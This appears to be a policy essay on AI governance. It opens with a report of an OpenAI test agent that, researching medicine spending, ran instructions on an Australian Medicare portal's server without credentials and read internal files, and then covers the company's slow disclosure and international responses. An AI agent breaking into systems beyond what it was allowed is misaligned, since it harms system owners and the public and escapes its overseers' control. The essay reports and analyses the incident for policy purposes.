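During an internal test, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research public spending on medicine. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it found a way to run instructions on the portal's server through the public reporting page. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent read internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

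| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
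| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI took at least four weeks to pass on what it knew, and the Australian government then took nine days to tell its prime minister and AI experts. Australian agencies share the blame for the second delay. But the government had not noticed the intrusion in the 83 days before OpenAI's email, and Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the government might never have noticed it otherwise.

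At the hearing, Jo Briskey, who chairs the parliamentary committee on AI, called the breach "utterly unacceptable". Kwon apologised and conceded that OpenAI's response was not good enough. He said the company had wanted more of the facts before it told anybody, but would now give notice even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company reported a later intrusion to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

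Australia could do little more than complain. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese protested directly to Altman and set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime and whether existing law was adequate, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Government sources thought a breach of Australian law was unlikely, according to ABC coverage cited in The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Computer-crime laws usually depend on what a person intended, which is hard to establish when a program chose the method itself. Ministers are considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which OpenAI supports, and plan an AI safety law for 2027.

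The case is good evidence that outsiders cannot check what happens inside an American laboratory. It is weaker evidence that concentration caused the harm, because a small company's agent could have exploited the same old portal. OpenAI's size also helped with the clean-up. It was spending more than $500,000 a day on a review of its records, which few smaller developers could afford, and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia, but Australians cannot check this.

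A government doesn't need its own frontier laboratory to fix much of this. A law requiring any developer to report a breach within, say, 72 hours would have revealed the Medicare incident in mid-August. It would not have helped between June and August, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident.

### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

In September, Washington and Beijing set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that they had also agreed to hold talks on the most advanced systems, with another exchange due by November. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power station, Chinese officials could mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call over the channel might prevent retaliation.

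Concentration also affects which countries get heard. China has a formal channel because it has frontier developers and could retaliate. Australia, one of America's closest allies, learned about its own breach from an email to a public inbox.

Europe, Canada and Japan have no formal role in a channel between the American and Chinese governments. They can brief American officials before meetings, ask for reports afterwards or open their own talks with Beijing. The EU has the most independent influence, since it can fine American developers and restrict their models. Canada and Japan depend more on persuasion, for instance through Canada's proposed technology stability board, which Washington does not need to join.

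Amodei's proposed step of coordination among democracies sounds more inclusive, and Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules. But nearly all the companies that would set the limits are American, so European governments could end up approving terms that others had already worked out.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects more broadly that risks of the size Amodei describes extend beyond any one alliance. It calls for a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI, and for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to have a central role in setting testing and reporting standards. That would be fairer, though probably slow for a technology whose leading models change every few months. China's reaction is a reason to take the objection seriously. Alberto quotes the state-run newspaper Global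 Times calling Amodei's plan an attempt to exclude China from AI governance.

### What middle powers could do together

Countries too small to bargain alone could pool three things: their purchases, their testing staff or their computing power.

Pooling demand is the cheapest option. If the governments of Canada, Japan, Britain and the EU's member states bought AI services on common terms, they could require suppliers to report breaches of public systems quickly, let government experts test new models and announce planned withdrawals in advance. A supplier that refused would risk losing all of these customers at once. The contracts could not override an American export order, and governments that already depend on a supplier would find it hard to leave. Such a contract would still have helped Australia, because it would have required OpenAI to notify the government promptly instead of letting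 the company choose when to do so.

Pooled testing addresses outsiders' inability to check frontier models. Britain has experienced testers and the EU has legal powers, so the Commission could try to appoint British, Canadian or Japanese experts under the AI Act. Aviation shows the value of a second opinion. After the second 737 Max crash in March 2019, authorities in China and Europe grounded the plane before the American regulator did. But pooling would not protect foreign testers from another order like the one in June.

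*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Robinson, Segerie and colleagues, 2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could feasibly pool compute to build frontier models, and that their sovereignty, security and prosperity depend on doing so. Today's public supercomputers are far too small to train one. The planned European gigafactories would be large enough to start, but the partners would have to give a single project most of the capacity that thousands of researchers and companies want to share.

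### Would another laboratory quicken the race?

The main safety objection to such a project is that it would add a competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that each decide how much safety to sacrifice for speed. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. Teams also take bigger risks when they know more about each other's progress, which counts against OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores. The scores could help to police a shared limit, but until one exists, rivals can mostly use them to judge how fast they need to go.

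Anthropic is the closest thing to a test. Amodei founded it partly to make the whole industry more careful, and he acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks the company's example has been worth it, because rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff. thezvi answers that Anthropic's strategy makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that those practices are still inadequate. Both effects seem real, but we can't tell which was larger without knowing how the past six years would have gone without Anthropic.

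How much the objection matters depends on how good the new laboratory is, because pressure on a leader comes mainly from its closest rivals. If a European or multinational laboratory stayed a year behind, it would give OpenAI and Anthropic little reason to hurry. If it caught up, it would add to the race, and any agreement to slow down would need the consent of one more laboratory and one more government. Public funding would have one advantage, since governments could make compliance with a joint limit a condition of the money, but that limit would have to be settled first.

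The objection is much weaker for a fallback. Governments that run a good-enough model in case an American one becomes unavailable are using existing capabilities, so they give the leaders no new reason to speed up. Users can remove the safeguards of an open-weight fallback, which is a reason to choose one no stronger than the work requires. This is easier for hospital notes than for cyber defence.
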